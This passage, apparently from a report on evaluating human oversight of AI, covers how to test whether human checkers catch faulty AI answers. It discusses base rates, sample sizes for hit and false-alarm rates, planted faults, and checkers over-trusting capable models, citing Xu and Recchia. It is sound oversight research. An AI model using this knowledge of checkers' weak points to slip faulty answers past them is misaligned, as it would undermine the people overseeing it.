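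The second set also tests whether checkers know the rate. Here the flagged share fell from 15% to 5.4%, so the checkers responded to the change, but when faults were rare they flagged far more answers than were faulty. The test is valid only if the company doesn't tell the checkers the rate or choose faults that are easier to see in one set than in the other. The company should also give checkers feedback only if they would get it in their normal work.

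When people write or choose their own answers with an AI's help, there may be no flags to count, so researchers should report accuracy separately for questions the AI gets right and questions it gets wrong, as Xu and colleagues did. The questions it gets wrong matter more for oversight, and a test needs enough of them. The 20-minute research experiment by Recchia and colleagues had too few.

The number of known faults and sound answers in a test also limits what a company can claim about its checkers. If the checkers catch 60 of 100 faults, the 95% range for their hit rate is about 50% to 70%. To show that their false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, they would have to judge about 3,000 sound answers with no false alarms. If one answer in 1,000 is faulty, experts would have to label about 100,000 answers to find 100 natural faults. Companies will therefore often plant faults instead, and they should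 say when they have.

Results for one AI system may not hold for the next. Recchia and colleagues ask researchers to test whether an oversight method still works as problems get harder and models more capable. They also note that checkers who know a model is very competent may assume it is also trustworthy. A realistic test would therefore tell checkers the AI's track record, if they would know it in practice, and would include errors made by the most capable model they will have to oversee.
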